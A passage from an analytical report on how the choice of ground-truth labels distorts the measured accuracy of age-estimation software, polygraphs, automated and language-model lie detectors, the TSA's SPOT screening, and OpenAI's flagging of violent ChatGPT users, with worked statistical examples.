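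It may also understate the danger, for two reasons. First, NIST's chart covers 16-year-olds, and the program would probably misclassify 17-year-olds more often. Second, the Home Office plans to use the program only on people whose age officers doubt. Most of the children in that group look old for their age, while NIST's 16-year-olds include many who look 16 or younger. The program may well misjudge the same faces that officers do.

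### How a challenge age changes the errors

Shops can allow for estimates that are too high by using a *challenge age*, a cut-off above the legal minimum. For example, a supermarket that may not sell alcohol to anyone under 18 can set the program to 25 and ask anyone with a lower estimate for identification. The table shows how often Cognitec's 2025 program gave people an estimate at or above each of two challenge ages, averaged across both sexes and the six birth regions. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated these rates from the immigration office photographs.

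| True age | Estimated 25 or over | Estimated 28 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 18 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 19 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 12.5% | 3.2% |

A challenge age of 25 protects nearly all the 17-year-olds, but 87.5% of 20-year-olds also get an estimate below 25. A 20-year-old in a supermarket can show a passport, but a 20-year-old asylum seeker without documents may be housed with children until social workers have assessed him. The leaked Home Office report warned that a threshold of 25 would classify a "large" number of adults as children.

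NIST's summary makes this drawback look small. NIST estimates that a challenge age of 25 would affect about 14% of adults, but the estimate gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. A shop's customers might be spread that evenly, but most adults whom an officer could mistake for a 17-year-old are in their late teens or twenties.

Raising the challenge age can also widen the relative gap between groups. Lighthouse Reports found that, at a challenge age of 18, Cognitec's newer program was more than twice as likely to misclassify a 16-year-old from West Africa as it was to misclassify one from Eastern Europe. At 24, it was more than ten times as likely.

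Suppose, for example, that the estimates for 16-year-olds average 18.5 in group A and 16.5 in group B, and the estimates for 20-year-olds average 20.5. Each set of estimates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

| Challenge age | 16-year-olds in A classified as adults | 16-year-olds in B classified as adults | Ratio of A to B | 20-year-olds classified as children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
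| 18 | 57.9% | 27.4% | 2.1 | 15.9% |
| 20 | 27.4% | 8.1% | 3.4 | 42.1% |
| 22 | 8.1% | 1.4% | 5.8 | 72.6% |
| 24 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 10.3 | 91.9% |

A bell curve falls proportionally faster further from its centre. A challenge age of 24 is 5.5 years above the average estimate for group A and 7.5 years above the average for group B, so almost no estimates for group B are that high. Children in both groups are much less likely to be misclassified than at a cut-off of 18, and the difference between the groups' error rates shrinks from about 30 percentage points to just over one. But if the groups are the same size, about ten of every eleven children still misclassified belong to group A.

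A small ratio is therefore not necessarily a good sign. NIST measures inequality between groups with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same error rate and rises towards 1 as the errors become concentrated in a few groups. For 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25, Cognitec's 2025 program scored 0.55. A program from the Chinese developer Hangzhuo AIlu scored 0.13, but it misclassified at least a third of the 17-year-olds in every group. Cognitec's program was much safer for every group. An agency should publish the error rate for each group as well as any ratio, so that readers can see whether similar error rates are low or high.

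An agency could instead set a higher challenge age for groups whose ages the program tends to overestimate. Officers would then need to know where each person came from, which may also be in dispute, and the agency would have to justify treating people differently by origin.

### Comparing estimates with social workers' findings

Once the program is in use, the obvious check is to compare its estimates with the findings of social workers, who interview people whose age remains in dispute. Border officers' judgments have already been compared in a similar way. Between July and December 2025, officials judged 1,885 people to be adults, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. More than half went on to a full assessment, which had found 326 to be children by the time the figures appeared. Another 377 cases were pending.

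The article gives the error rate as 17% (326 of 1,885). This counts every pending case, and every case that nobody reassessed, as a correct decision. If all 377 people with pending cases turned out to be children, the rate would be 37%. The rate among completed assessments must be higher than 17%. If the pending cases are among the people sent for assessment, between 566 and 1,508 assessments were complete, and 22% to 58% of them found that the person was a child.

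Jha reports a still higher figure from an earlier inspection, in which the borders inspectorate examined 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 (76%) were children. With only 29 cases, the confidence interval runs from about 58% to 88%. These people may also have been unusually likely to be children, since someone had a reason to refer them to a local authority. Nobody knows how many of the others treated as adults were children, because their ages were not assessed.

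None of these percentages can be compared directly with the results for Cognitec's program. The officers' figures give the share of people they judged to be adults who were later found to be children. NIST's figures give the share of 16-year-olds whom the program judged to be adults. To calculate the same rate for officers, the Home Office would need to know how many children they had correctly accepted as children. To count the opposite error, it would also need to know how many adults they had accepted as children.

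The social workers' findings can also be wrong. Social workers put both BSB and ASB in their twenties, but the tribunal found that they were 16, so a program that agreed with the tribunal would have been marked wrong in both cases. Social workers also give young people the benefit of the doubt, so some of the 326 may be adults.

Agreement is especially hard to interpret if the same things mislead both the program and the social workers. Suppose social workers are right in 85% of cases and the program in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 71% of the time. If hardship makes young people look older to both, and the program is wrong whenever the social workers are, they will agree 95% of the time. A program that was always right would agree with them only 85% of the time. If social workers saw the program's estimate before making their own, agreement could rise further without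 either becoming more accurate.

The Home Office could avoid some of these problems by running a trial in which the program estimated the age of every person whose age officers doubted, without showing the estimates to the officers or the social workers. The Home Office would then send a random sample of these people for full assessment, including people who had not objected when officers judged them to be adults. This would remove the bias from selective referral and keep the estimates from influencing the assessments used to check them.

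Mistakes shared by the program and the social workers would remain. To look for them, researchers could seek birth records, school registers and relatives' documents for everyone in the sample, and compare the ages these established with the program's and the social workers' estimates. They would probably find such evidence for only some people, and would need to report how those people differed from the rest in nationality, sex and estimated age.

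## Lies told by people: how the source of the labels changes measured accuracy

No official record shows who has lied, so researchers who need labels for deception either arrange for people to lie or find out afterwards who did. Each method leaves some people out of the sample, and a lie detector can look far more accurate on those who remain than it is on everyone who takes the test.

### What each kind of label certifies

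| Source of the label | What it certifies | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a laboratory | A researcher told this person to lie or to tell the truth | People who chose to lie and would suffer if caught |
| Confession | The person admitted the act | Guilty people who never confess, and innocent people whom nobody clears |
| Court verdict | The court found the charge proved or not proved | People whom prosecutors never charged, and defendants who never testified |
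| Physical evidence | Something happened that conflicts with the statement | People whose acts left no trace |
| Game | The player's statement conflicts with the cards or the known answer | People with more to lose than a prize |

Laboratory researchers have the most control. In a mock crime, some volunteers steal an object and deny it, while others know nothing about it, so the researcher knows what each person did. Other tasks give weaker labels. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection*, Loconte (2026) gives the example of volunteers told to invent a holiday in Mexico. The researcher cannot tell how much of each story comes from a real trip somewhere else.

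Even a perfectly accurate label from a laboratory study applies only to lies told in the laboratory. The National Research Council argued in its 2003 review that if a polygraph does well with a mock crime, one can conclude only that it works for similar people in similar situations. Only one of the laboratory studies of specific incidents that the Council reviewed gave participants a stake that mattered to their future, and that study was too small to be useful. Games have a similar weakness because the rules permit deception and players have little reason to feel guilty about it.

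Court verdicts come from cases with real stakes, but they are judgments about guilt, not about whether a particular statement was a lie. One popular dataset of 121 transcripts of trial video clips labels clips of defendants as deceptive and clips of witnesses in the same trial as truthful. Yet a guilty defendant can say many true things, and a witness can lie. A program could also score well on these clips by learning how defendants talk, without learning anything about lies.

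Physical evidence sometimes exposes errors in the other labels, although even DNA cannot show what a person believed when answering a question. Russano et al. (2005) describe a case in which courts convicted a group of boys who had confessed to an attack, although no physical evidence conclusively linked them to it. They served up to 12 years. Another man later confessed, and DNA from the scene confirmed his guilt. Any study that used the boys' confessions as labels would have recorded their original denials as lies.

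### The comparison question test

In criminal investigations, polygraph examiners mostly use the *comparison question test*. They ask *relevant* questions about the crime, such as whether the suspect took the money, and *comparison* questions about past behaviour, such as whether he ever stole from someone who trusted him. The examiner chooses and presents the comparison questions so that nearly everyone will lie, or at least feel unsure, when answering them.

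In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and an innocent person to the comparison questions. The examiner compares the two sets of reactions and judges the person deceptive or truthful, or the test inconclusive. The test can misjudge an innocent suspect who finds an accusation of murder more alarming than a question about his childhood. The National Research Council reported evidence that truthful people may react as examiners expect liars to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty.

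### How confessions hide a test's errors

Most field studies of the polygraph take their labels from confessions. Police commonly interrogate a suspect because he has failed the polygraph, so the test helps to produce the label that researchers later use to judge it. A guilty person who passes goes home without confessing. An innocent person who fails is interrogated but usually does not confess, and the case remains unsolved. Studies that rely on confessions therefore leave out both kinds of error.

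An invented example shows how much the source of the labels can change measured accuracy. Suppose police have 400 burglaries, each with two suspects, one guilty and one innocent. An examiner tests the suspects one at a time in random order and stops as soon as one fails. The charts reflect only how nervous people are that day, which has nothing to do with guilt, so guilty and innocent suspects alike fail half the time. Detectives interrogate everyone who fails. 40% of the guilty people they interrogate confess, and each confession also clears the other suspect.

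In each of two further burglaries, the guilty suspect passed and the innocent suspect failed, but the guilty suspect confessed after police found the stolen goods in his home.

| | All 600 tests | Tests with a label from a confession |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty, failed | 150 | 60 |
| Guilty, passed | 150 | 2 |
| Innocent, passed | 150 | 20 |
| Innocent, failed | 150 | 2 |

The test is right in 300 of 600 cases, the same as chance. In the sample researchers can study, it is right in 80 of 84 cases, or 95%. Having a second examiner score the charts without knowing who confessed would not help, because that examiner would see the same signs of nervousness and reach the same results.

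False confessions inflate measured accuracy further. Suppose the guilty suspect passes the polygraph, the innocent one fails, and the innocent one then confesses under interrogation. A study that relies on confessions will label the innocent suspect a liar and the guilty one truthful, so it will count both polygraph errors as correct results.

Nobody knows how often people confess falsely. Russano et al. cite an analysis in which about 20% of wrongful convictions exposed by DNA involved false admissions or confessions, but that is not the share of all confessions that are false. Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues explored whether physiological tests of what a person recognises could separate true confessions from false ones (*Distinguishing true from false confessions using physiological patterns of concealed information recognition*, 2020).

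The bias does not need such extreme conditions. The National Research Council imagined 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph. If 30% of those who fail confess and 10% of those who pass do, a study will include 60 who failed and 10 who passed. Its estimate of sensitivity will be 86%, when the true figure is 67%. In general,

apparent sensitivity = (*k* × true sensitivity) / (*k* × true sensitivity + 1 − true sensitivity),

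where *k* is how many times more likely guilty people are to confess if they fail than if they pass. In the council's example *k* is 3. If it were 6, a test that caught only half of the guilty would give the same 86%. A researcher who knew *k* could correct the estimate, but the field studies the council reviewed generally did not report whether suspects confessed because of the polygraph result.

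### The dispute over the polygraph's accuracy

The National Research Council found that only 57 of the 194 studies it examined met minimal scientific standards and had usable data on accuracy. It summarised their results with an accuracy index, which can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The median was 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 for seven sets of field data.

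The middle half of all these results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The council concluded that the polygraph does better than chance, but that this range probably overstates its accuracy in real investigations. In laboratory studies where about 10% of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43% to 100%.

If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width, index values of 0.81 to 0.91 mean that about 73% to 83% of each group get the right result at the cut-off where the two error rates are equal. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin said that the council had reported accuracy of 80–90% for single-issue tests, although the council had explicitly warned against reading its index as a percentage of correct answers.

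In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the research published since 2003. They concluded that its quality had changed little, that the test's error rate was still unknown, and that supporters had misrepresented the council's findings as proof of high accuracy.

Supporters of polygraph testing have tried to show that relying on confessions does not distort the results much. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, used cases from a large US government polygraph programme to compare guilty suspects who had confessed with those who had not confessed but were caught by other means. They found no significant difference in how well the polygraph detected the two groups.

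This is the right comparison, but it covers only guilty people who were caught. If investigators lose interest in a suspect who passes the polygraph, they are less likely to find other evidence against him, so the comparison group may also contain too few polygraph errors. The study also includes no innocent suspects, so it cannot show whether confessions inflate specificity.

Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, combined 138 datasets. They measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's guilt or innocence and the test result, scoring inconclusive results halfway between "deceptive" and "truthful". The correlation averaged 0.69 overall, 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. Accuracy rose with participants' motivation, and they argued that experiments, if anything, underestimate how well the test works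 in real cases.

But selection by confession would also make field results look better than laboratory results, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.76 doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Honts and colleagues themselves call it disturbing that the field studies used such similar methods, because nearly all of them determined guilt afterwards from a confession.

Their best evidence against the critics comes from two field studies that used pairs of people instead. When two people contradict each other about the same event, and neither can simply be mistaken, exactly one of them is lying. Suppose the polygraph is right with probability *p* for each person and its errors are independent. One person will then pass and the other fail with probability

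*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The share of pairs with opposite results is 50% for a useless test and 82% for a test that is right 90% of the time, so researchers can use it to estimate accuracy without knowing who lied. The two studies of pairs gave correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, compared with a simple average of 0.71 across the field studies. Honts and colleagues argued that if confessions had greatly inflated the other field results, the studies of pairs should have found lower accuracy.

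The method fails if the examiner knows that one of the two must be lying. An examiner who has just failed one person may expect the other to pass, and may put less emphasis on the relevant questions. If every pair got opposite results for this reason, the formula would give an accuracy of 100% even if the test did no better than chance. The studies of pairs are better evidence than another set of confessions only if different examiners tested the two people without knowing each other's results.

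To remove the bias that confessions introduce, investigators would have to keep the polygraph result from influencing the investigation. The National Research Council suggested filing results away without acting on them, or showing the examiner a dummy chart from someone else. It also suggested sending examiners trained actors posing as job applicants. It found no field experiments on the polygraph's validity. Agencies that trust the polygraph may think it wrong to withhold its results, but doctors faced similar objections when they began running controlled trials.

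### Testing recognition instead of lying

Labels are easier to obtain when the test measures something simpler than deception. In a *concealed information test*, the examiner asks about a detail that only the police and the culprit should know, such as where the victim was found, and offers several possible answers. A culprit should react most strongly to the correct one. With six options per question, an innocent person who doesn't know the details has a one in 36 chance of reacting most strongly to the correct answer on two questions in a row. This design therefore limits false positives, and researchers can estimate their rate without confessions.

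That estimate fails if the detail has appeared in the news or the examiner has accidentally revealed it. The design also doesn't show how many guilty people will react, since a culprit may not have noticed the detail. In the debate recorded by CREST, the psychologist Aldert Vrij called this the best polygraph test available. Honts and colleagues reply that nobody has established its accuracy in real investigations, where police rarely have suitable details. They estimate that even in Japan, the only country that uses it widely, investigators applied it in about 0.6% of criminal cases in 2018.

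Vrij also objected to examiners who quote accuracy figures for tests about a specific crime to promote much vaguer tests. Managers of sex offenders, for example, may ask whether an offender has done anything worrying in the past three months. The offender may not know what counts, and the examiner may ask about the wrong thing. In Kane's terms, the extrapolation step needs new evidence here because both the questions and the lies have changed.

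### Labels in 248 papers on automated lie detection

Unlike the polygraph, programs that look for lies in written or transcribed statements don't depend on bodily arousal, but they need far more labels. Loconte's thesis includes a systematic review of 248 papers that report a total of 5,148 trained models. He and his fellow reviewers sorted the papers by how each paper's researchers had established who was lying.

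| How researchers established the truth | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and verifiable | 34 (14%) | People describe an object or video that the researcher can check |
| Clear but not verifiable | 102 (41%) | People follow an instruction to invent an experience |
| Directly inferred | 35 (14%) | The researcher relies on a court's verdict |
| Indirectly inferred | 29 (12%) | The researcher relies on a website's undisclosed filter |
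| Mixed | 38 (15%) | The researcher combines datasets with different kinds of label |
| Not documented | 10 (4%) | |

Some of the inferred labels were very weak. In one study, a practitioner the researchers considered an expert decided which police reports were false, although both experts and lay people detect lies only slightly better than chance. In another, the researchers labelled a product review truthful if at least two users had marked it as helpful.

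About 43% of the papers dealt only with fake online reviews, and a quarter of all the papers used the same collection of hotel reviews. The collection has 800 TripAdvisor reviews, which count as truthful, and 800 reviews that crowd workers wrote on request about the same 20 Chicago hotels. Its labels are based on who wrote each review and why. People who choose to review a hotel may write differently from people a researcher recruits, even when both are telling the truth. To check for this, a researcher could ask crowd workers to write honest reviews of hotels they had visited and see whether the program classified those as fake.

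Most papers also studied only complete fabrications, and 82% used only English. The papers tested only 18% of the models on a different dataset from the one used to train them. They tested most of the rest on held-back cases from the same dataset, where any accidental difference between the truthful and deceptive texts would help the model just as it had in training.

### What happens on a new dataset

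Loconte trained FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, using three datasets of true and false statements about personal opinions, memories and future plans. After training on one or more of these datasets, the model correctly classified up to 79% of held-back statements from the same datasets. Its accuracy fell to chance on a dataset it had not seen in training.

The first result shows that the statements in each dataset contained usable signs of the label, and the second shows that these signs did not carry over to the others. Loconte concludes that deception has no "universal rule" and that a program needs examples of the kind of lie it will be used to detect. That may be right, but the signs could also have been accidents of how researchers collected each dataset. To test this, researchers could collect a second dataset on the same topic with different instructions and people. If accuracy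 fell there too, the program had probably learned the collection method.

The distinction matters little to a police force, because neither explanation supports using the 79% figure for suspects' statements. Either way, training a new program on such statements would require labels from confessions, verdicts or physical evidence.

Real lies are also harder to find because liars often change only part of a true story. Loconte collected 2,088 truthful and deceptive statements, with each lie marked inside an otherwise truthful account. He trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, for the task, and it reached 64% accuracy at best. Larger models might do better, but much of the accuracy in earlier studies may have come from asking people to invent the whole story.

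### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can judge a statement without any training on labelled lies. In 12 experiments, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine had a language model play more than 19,000 simulated judges with different personas and assess recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In one experiment, the judges were right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truthful statements, according to a university report, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

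The judges labeled 85.8% of the lies and 80.5% of the truthful statements as lies, so their verdicts hardly depended on whether the person was lying. If half the statements were lies, the judges were right about 53% of the time. In a sample of people who had confessed, the same judges would appear about 86% accurate.

The judges' bias also depended on the setting. They mostly suspected lies in short interrogations but mostly believed people talking about their friends. A developer who measured error rates in one setting could not assume they would hold in the other.

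Markowitz limited his conclusions to the model used in the study, and models have advanced a lot since then. A newer model may judge much more accurately. Testing this would still require recordings that have trustworthy labels and were not in the model's training data.

### iBorderCtrl

The European Union funded a lie detector for travellers in a project called iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Before a journey, a traveller would use a webcam to answer questions from an animated border guard, such as what was in their suitcase. Software analysed small facial movements and calculated a risk of deception, which border officers could see when the traveller arrived. The project ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

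The evidence for the software's accuracy came mainly from an earlier laboratory experiment. The developers asked about 30 volunteers to play either an honest traveller or one with something to hide, and the software was right about three-quarters of the time. The labels show that a volunteer followed the instruction to play a role. They do not cover smugglers, people travelling on false papers, or honest travellers who are frightened because an official's decision could change their lives.

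The sample was also too small to answer even the study's narrow question. If 15 of the volunteers were playing liars and the software caught 11 of them, its true sensitivity for such volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 89%. Each interview produced many short video clips, but thousands of clips of 30 people are still evidence about only 30 people. If clips of the same person appear in both the training set and the test set, a program can also score well by recognising the face.

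The border trials could show whether the cameras worked, how long interviews took and how often the software flagged volunteers, but not how many liars it caught, because nobody had independently established which volunteers were lying. If all of them were honest, every flag was a false alarm, and the trials could at most estimate specificity. The project could also have estimated sensitivity by sending people with hidden goods or false travel stories through the crossings among the other volunteers, without telling the officers who they were.

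## Intent: outcomes that intervention prevents anyone from observing

In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up, and soon wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and police arrested him in May. The OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, concludes that the report "plausibly prevented harm". Nobody can check this, because the arrest made it impossible to observe what he would have done otherwise.

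### Intention, plan, risk and conduct

An *intention* is what a person means to do. A *plan* is a set of steps for doing it, and a novelist or an angry ex-boyfriend may write one down without meaning to carry it out. *Risk* is the probability that someone will cause harm within some period. A man who becomes violent when drunk may be a high risk even when he intends no harm. *Conduct* is what people do. It can differ from what they intended, since many people abandon their intentions and many assaults begin in unplanned quarrels.

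The Florida man described a plan to wait for the woman in a car park, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun. His lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to the South Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The man pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today's coverage.

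The plea is good evidence of what he did, since the woman had kept many of his threatening messages. It does not show that he intended to kill her, or how likely he was to try. If a developer recorded his case as a correctly predicted murder, a program that was only good at recognising stalkers would appear to be good at predicting killings.

### How stopping people removes the label

Suppose a program reads messages from 10,000 people and flags 100 of them as likely to carry out an attack. Police stop all 100. Over the following year, ten of the other 9,900 people carry out attacks.

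| | Would have attacked | Would not have attacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and stopped | unobserved | unobserved | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |

Let *x* be the number of flagged people who would have attacked if the police had left them alone. It could be anything from 0 to 100, so the data fit a wide range of error rates:

- positive predictive value = *x* / 100, which is between 0% and 100%
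- sensitivity = *x* / (*x* + 10), which is between 0% and 91%
- specificity = 9,890 / (9,990 − *x*), which is between 99% and 100%

Specificity looks excellent for any value of *x* because the program flags so few people. If it had picked its 100 people at random, the table would probably look much the same, so a police force could truthfully advertise "at least 99% specificity" for a program that did nothing useful.

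Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long known a similar problem, *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. The standard example of selective labels is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can observe the outcome that a risk score is supposed to predict. Stopping every flagged person likewise removes all the evidence about whether the flags were right, whereas relying on confessions to validate a polygraph hides only some of its errors.

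Researchers usually estimate the missing outcomes from similar people whom nobody stopped. This works only if the records contain everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. A judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that no database includes, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that researchers cannot adjust for a factor they do not observe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain all of that information. One reason is that there may be no similar people whom nobody stopped, as when police stop everyone who names a victim and a date.

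Retraining can make the problem worse if the developer uses only data from people whom nobody stopped, because those data will lack the cases the program is meant to recognise. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a deployed model accepts only one kind of person, all of whom have the same outcome, so repeated retraining on those people never adds data about anyone else.

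### Recovering some of the missing outcomes

A developer who makes no assumptions can still report the full range of error rates that fit the data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) does this for estimates of severe losses. It also shows how to choose which further outcomes to collect, based on how much each would narrow the range relative to its cost.

Decision-makers often differ in strictness, which lets researchers compare a program's choices with a human's. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge detains 50, and 40 of the 950 she releases commit an offence. The strict judge detains 200, and 24 of the 800 he releases commit one. If he detains everyone she would have detained, about 16 of the extra 150 people he detains (11%) would have offended. Researchers can then have a program choose 150 people to detain from the 950 the lenient judge released.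 If more than 16 of those 150 offended, the program chose better than the strict judge. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) credits this general approach to Lakkaraju and colleagues and notes that it avoids having to guess every missing outcome.

The comparison is the easiest to defend ethically because it changes nobody's treatment. But it depends on random assignment, and it provides no information about the roughly 50 people both judges would detain, who may be the most dangerous. It also works only when the outcome is fairly common. If the outcome were terrorist attacks instead of ordinary offences, the count for both judges would probably be zero.

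An agency can create its own comparison by *randomising near the threshold*. Suppose the police take the 40 lowest-scoring of the 100 flagged people and leave 20 of them, chosen at random, alone, and one of those 20 carries out an attack. The attack rate among the 40 could plausibly be as high as 25%, or ten people. The police still can't observe what the 60 with higher scores would do without intervention, so *x* could be anywhere from 1 to 70. To narrow the range further, they would have to assume something about how risk rises with the score, which is part of what they are trying to test.

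*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates this dilemma to "bandit" problems, in which a gambler learns what a slot machine pays only by playing it. Here, someone may die as a result of the experiment. No police force could decide by coin toss to leave the Florida man alone. Randomisation is more acceptable for mild measures, such as whether to search a borderline traveller's bag, and when a second safeguard can catch a mistake.

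Agencies can also follow up on people they decided not to act on. If the harm is discovered and investigators can connect it with the right person, this fills in the bottom row of the table but not the top. Following up may also require the agency to keep watching thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

When no outcome is available, researchers sometimes ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* takes this approach with cardiac arrest patients whose chance of recovery nobody could observe. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. Both methods substitute expert judgement for the missing outcome, and experts can share a mistake, as the officials who agreed on ASB's age did.

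### SPOT and the search for "mal-intent"

In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deployed a behaviour-detection programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) at 42 airports. By 2012 it had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. Working in pairs, officers spent less than 30 seconds on an average passenger and gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who reached a set number of points were searched and engaged in casual conversation. If their points then passed a higher threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, the officers called the police.

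According to TSA's planning documents, the aim of SPOT was to find people with "mal-intent". TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), commissioned a study to test SPOT, but the study used different labels. Larry Willis, who managed the research, told Congress that a "high-risk" traveller was one who carried serious prohibited or illegal items or was arrested because of their conduct (*Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*, 2011). The study compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had picked out using SPOT with 71,589 selected at random. Willis reported that SPOT was nine times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk traveller.

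Screening people at random was a good idea because it showed how often passengers whom nobody suspected had the same outcomes, which was about 1 in 750. If the ninefold figure applies to that rate, about 1 in 83 of the passengers SPOT picked out were high-risk. Arrests were rarer, at about 1 in 10,000 randomly screened passengers, so the comparison for arrests depended on roughly seven people.

In *Aviation Security* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported serious faults in how DHS carried out the study. Officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less thoroughly. Local managers decided whether their airports took part, and some officers called out whatever number came to mind instead of following the random procedure. Most of the random screening took place between July and September,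 but only a third of the SPOT screening did, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of traveller.

More seriously, the arrest label depended partly on the SPOT score. Suppose officers called the police at ten points, and SPOT passengers started their search with six points while random passengers started with none. If one passenger from each group gained four more points during the search, only the SPOT passenger would reach ten and could be arrested. GAO found that starting with points had made SPOT passengers more likely to meet a police officer. Most of those arrested were wanted on warrants, drunk, disorderly or suspected of entering the country illegally, whereas every randomly selected person arrested had forged documents or serious prohibited or illegal items.

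GAO also describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers chosen for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to be sent for further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers of similar physical appearance. The researchers concluded that the initial difference had more to do with profiling than with behaviour.

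DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It argued that the study's flaws were too small to overturn its result, that GAO's statistical methods were misleading, and that laboratory research on trivial lies had little bearing on suicide attackers. DHS was right that laboratory results may not carry over to attackers, but evidence that SPOT worked on them was still missing. GAO replied that it had repeated the contractor's analysis with the same methods. It had then extended the analysis to all the referrals and found that 20 of the 41 behavioural signs were more common among passengers *without* at least one of the high-risk outcomes. But GAO considered the underlying records too unreliable to support either side's conclusions about the signs.

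DHS also said that SPOT tried only to identify people who showed fear or stress and should have extra screening, not liars or terrorists. That claim is easier to support, but it justifies spending about $900 million only if frightened passengers are more likely to be dangerous. A drug smuggler and a bomber may both be nervous, so catching smugglers does not show that officers would catch a bomber. JASON, a scientific advisory group, had made this objection in 2008. TSA wrote in its plan for measuring performance that the relationship between its high-risk outcomes and actual terrorists was "not expected to be precisely measured".

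Routine operation did not supply the missing evidence. At 49 airports over two years, officers made about 61,000 referrals, which led to 365 arrests (0.6%). TSA passed some cases to other agencies to look for links with terrorism, but rarely if ever learned what they found. It later cut the programme's funding and shortened the list of signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that TSA still had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on the new list, and that 137 of the 178 sources TSA cited were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and presentations.

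### What OpenAI counts as a correct flag

ChatGPT's monitoring system has much more direct evidence of intent than a passenger's face, since users may write down exactly what they are thinking. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and other automated tools search for signs of violence or other misuse, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. The reviewers decide whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules, may carry out an act of violence, or poses little risk. More serious cases are investigated further, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time.

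In practice, a flag therefore counts as correct when a reviewer upholds it. The reviewer judges both whether the user broke a rule and whether the user may become violent, so a high rate of upheld flags could come entirely from rule-breaking and would not show that the system can predict violence. Reviewers also read the same text as the classifier and know it was flagged, much as SPOT officers knew whom they had picked out. OpenAI lets users appeal against bans, but appeals do not catch threats that a reviewer wrongly dismissed.

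OpenAI could get better labels by mixing unflagged conversations into the reviewers' queue without telling them which were flagged. This would test the reviewers as well as the classifier, but staff would have to read private conversations that gave no cause for concern. The reviewers may not have time for this, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up. If they read the most alarming conversations first, they will uphold a larger share of flags than they would if they reviewed them all.

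OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The Community Safety Report it plans to publish in 2027 would be more informative if it included how often police found weapons or other signs of preparation, since these are evidence of a plan from outside the chat. It should also count users whom reviewers decided not to refer and who later became violent. In at least one public case, the mistaken decision not to refer became visible because nobody had stopped the user. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologizing to the Canadian community of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police to an account that the company had banned in June.

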